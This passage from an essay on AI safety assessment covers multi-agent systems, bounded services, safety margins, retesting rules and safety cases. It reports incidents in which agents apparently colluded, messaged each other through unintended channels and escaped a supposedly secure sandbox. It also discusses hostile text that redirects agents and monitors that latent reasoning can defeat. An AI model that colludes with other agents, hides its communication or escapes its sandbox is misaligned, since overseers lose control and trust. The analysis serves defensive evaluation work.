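Less than two months after the attack, OpenAI included a section on unintended communication between agents in GPT-6 Astra's system card. One test covers proactive searches, and another checks whether the model engages with messages from external agents. These are sensible tests of one agent's tendencies, but they can't fully replace tests of a large group, where an agent with a slight tendency to respond may receive hundreds of messages.

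Even very good resistance to hostile messages may not be enough at that scale. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79% of attempts to redirect it through hostile text in the material it was working with, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. If 1,000 such attempts reached a group of agents and each had an independent 0.21% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 88%. An affected agent could then message other agents that trust it more than they would a stranger.

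Working with groups of agents is also becoming normal. OpenAI found that a growing number of its researchers run four or more agents at once, counting the subagents their agents start. An assessment would need to test groups of realistic size with the communication channels they will have in practice, including shared files and caches that nobody intended as channels.

Many agents can be safer than one if each has narrow permissions. An agent that writes research code doesn't need permission to approve it, and a reviewer with no stake in the result may catch what the first agent left out. This works only if the reviewer is independent. In Google's quantum project, separate teams and a formal checker gave some independence, while the Hugging Face agents had enough contact to collude.

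### When the system is a set of bounded services

Drexler's services, which do one kind of task and then stop, are the most promising of these designs for safety. A service that simulates circuits, for example, needs no access to the internet or its own weights, and it keeps no memory between jobs. Assessors can test it against a fairly short list of things it can do.

Harm may come from combining services. One service could find weak points in a network, another could write programs to test them, and a third could draft convincing emails to hospital staff. Each might pass its own assessment, since all three tasks have legitimate uses, but somebody who can connect them has most of what an attack requires. The claim that the services are unable to cause this harm then holds only when they are used separately, so assessors have to test the complete chain.

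Assessors also have to check whether the limits last. A company that finds the handovers slow will be tempted to give the planning service a memory and let it call the other services directly. The services would then gradually become a single agent without anyone announcing a new architecture.

| Change | Assumption that fails | Safety argument it weakens most | What to test again | How risk could fall |
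|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better harness | Tested system is the one in use | It could not do the harm | Near misses, using the new harness | Stricter permissions, better records |
| Search with evaluators | Tested system is the one in use | It could not do the harm | Success over many attempts | People examine the result before using it |
| Continual learning | Weights stay fixed; enough time to retest | It would not try | Copies with months of experience | Corrections last; developers can restore old versions |
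| Latent reasoning | Reasoning is readable | Safeguards would stop it | Monitors, using planted misbehaviour | Better ways to read internal states |
| Many cooperating agents | One agent is the right unit | Safeguards would stop it; it would not try | Large groups with realistic channels | Separate permissions, independent review |
| Bounded services | One agent is the right unit | It could not do the harm, as a set | The complete chain of services | Narrow access, no lasting memory |

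Real changes will often combine several rows of the table. For a research system with many agents, a learned memory and latent reasoning, almost none of the original assessment would still apply, even if each change had tested well on its own.

### Margins and retesting

The simplest response is a safety margin, in which a developer acts before a model reaches the threshold. If time horizons double every *D* months and the next assessment is *T* months away, the horizon will grow in the meantime by a factor of

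2<sup>*T*/*D*</sup>

With a doubling time of four months, the margin has to be:

| Time to the next assessment | Growth in the horizon |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 1.7 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times |
| 12 months | 8 times |

A new harness could add to this at any point. If developers expect one to lengthen the horizon by 50%, the six-month margin rises from 2.8 to 4.2 (1.5 × 2.8). So a developer concerned about tasks that take a work month, about 167 hours, would have to act once the model's horizon reached 40 hours.

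OpenAI used another kind of margin in August, when it said that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra, citing early test results and expert judgement. This standard is easier to meet than showing that the model has reached the threshold, so safeguards start earlier. Both kinds of margin work for gradual improvement along a known scale, but they are little use against a change that adds a new route to harm. No multiple of a single agent's cyber score would have predicted the message board.

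Retesting rules are meant to catch such changes. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power, or after six months of further training and other improvements in getting results from a model. A new harness needs no training, so it would not meet the computing threshold, but the six-month rule would eventually cover it. OpenAI's framework also applies to a significant change in how the company deploys an existing model, if the change makes the old assessment inapplicable. This is a good principle, but the company decides what counts as significant.

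Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI have to update their report on a model when they have reason to think something has materially undermined the case for its safety. The code's examples include further training, access to new tools, more computing power during use and a new way of building the model into other systems. For their most capable models, developers generally have to update the report at least every six months. The code also asks for lighter tests in between, at points that developers set in advance.

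These rules would cover a better harness, and probably search and many-agent systems as well, but they fit continual learning poorly. A system that learns every day undergoes further training every day, so either the developer must update the report constantly or somebody has to decide how much learning is material. A workable rule might set limits on behaviour instead. The developer would run a set of tests every night and start a full assessment whenever, say, the refusal rate fell by more than two points. Some of the tests would have to change over time, because the system might come to recognise a fixed set.

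### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety cases as part of a new process that also requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release, and a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

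Starting a risk assessment before or during training matters more for future systems than for present ones. If a developer waits until just before release to assess a model, agents inside the company may already have spent months working on its successor. The Hugging Face attack happened during an evaluation, before any customer had used the system.

A safety case can also state its assumptions. The safety case for the plant team's agent might include this claim: "The agent can't leak the photographs, because its sandbox has no network connection, and nobody can change that setting without a second person's approval." If the team later gives the agent web access, everyone can see which part of the argument no longer holds. With only a list of test scores, they would have to work out what the scores had depended on.

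OpenAI's return to training shows how a developer can redesign a system to make it easier to argue that the system is safe. The company briefly paused training of its most capable models and resumed only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI can now rely less on models choosing to stay away from other people's websites. But the agents in July had also been in a supposedly secure test, and OpenAI concluded that it should not rely "on sandboxing alone". It now has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape their boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from.

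A persuasive case can still be wrong. If it depends on five independent assumptions and each is 95% likely to hold, there is only a 77% chance that all of them do. Developers also write their own cases and have strong commercial reasons to find them convincing, and outsiders who never see the document can't check it for missing assumptions. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Neither arrangement lets competitors, regulators or the public check the reasoning.

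### Whether assessing future designs is speculation

Critics can object that nobody can assess a system that doesn't exist. There is nothing to test, so an assessor has to guess both the design and its effects. Earlier guesses have been wrong. In 2019, for example, Drexler described a world of narrow services, but the industry built general models that do thousands of tasks. A detailed safety plan for his services would have missed much of what mattered about those models. Assessing imaginary systems also takes time that assessors could spend on GPT-6.2 Astra, which already has enough problems to occupy them.

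The objection is right about detailed forecasts. At present, a claim that a model with continual learning has, say, a 12% chance of causing a disaster would be worthless. A developer might also use such speculation to reject a design that would have been safer.

A developer can list the assumptions behind its present assessment without predicting which will fail. Before July 2026, "The agents can't communicate with one another" was presumably such an assumption. Anyone who suggested then that 1,200 isolated agents might organise themselves might well have been told that this was speculation. But the assumption could have been tested on the existing architecture by deliberately trying to get messages from one agent to another, as OpenAI now does continuously.

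Developers can test some of the other assumptions with what they already have. They could train a copy of a current model on six months of its own agents' records, then rerun the safety tests and compare the results with the original's. They could also train and test small looped models to find out how quickly monitoring gets worse as the number of loops grows. These experiments would cost far less than training a frontier system. The results might not carry over fully to such a system, but they would give developers some idea of which tests to run first when it arrives.
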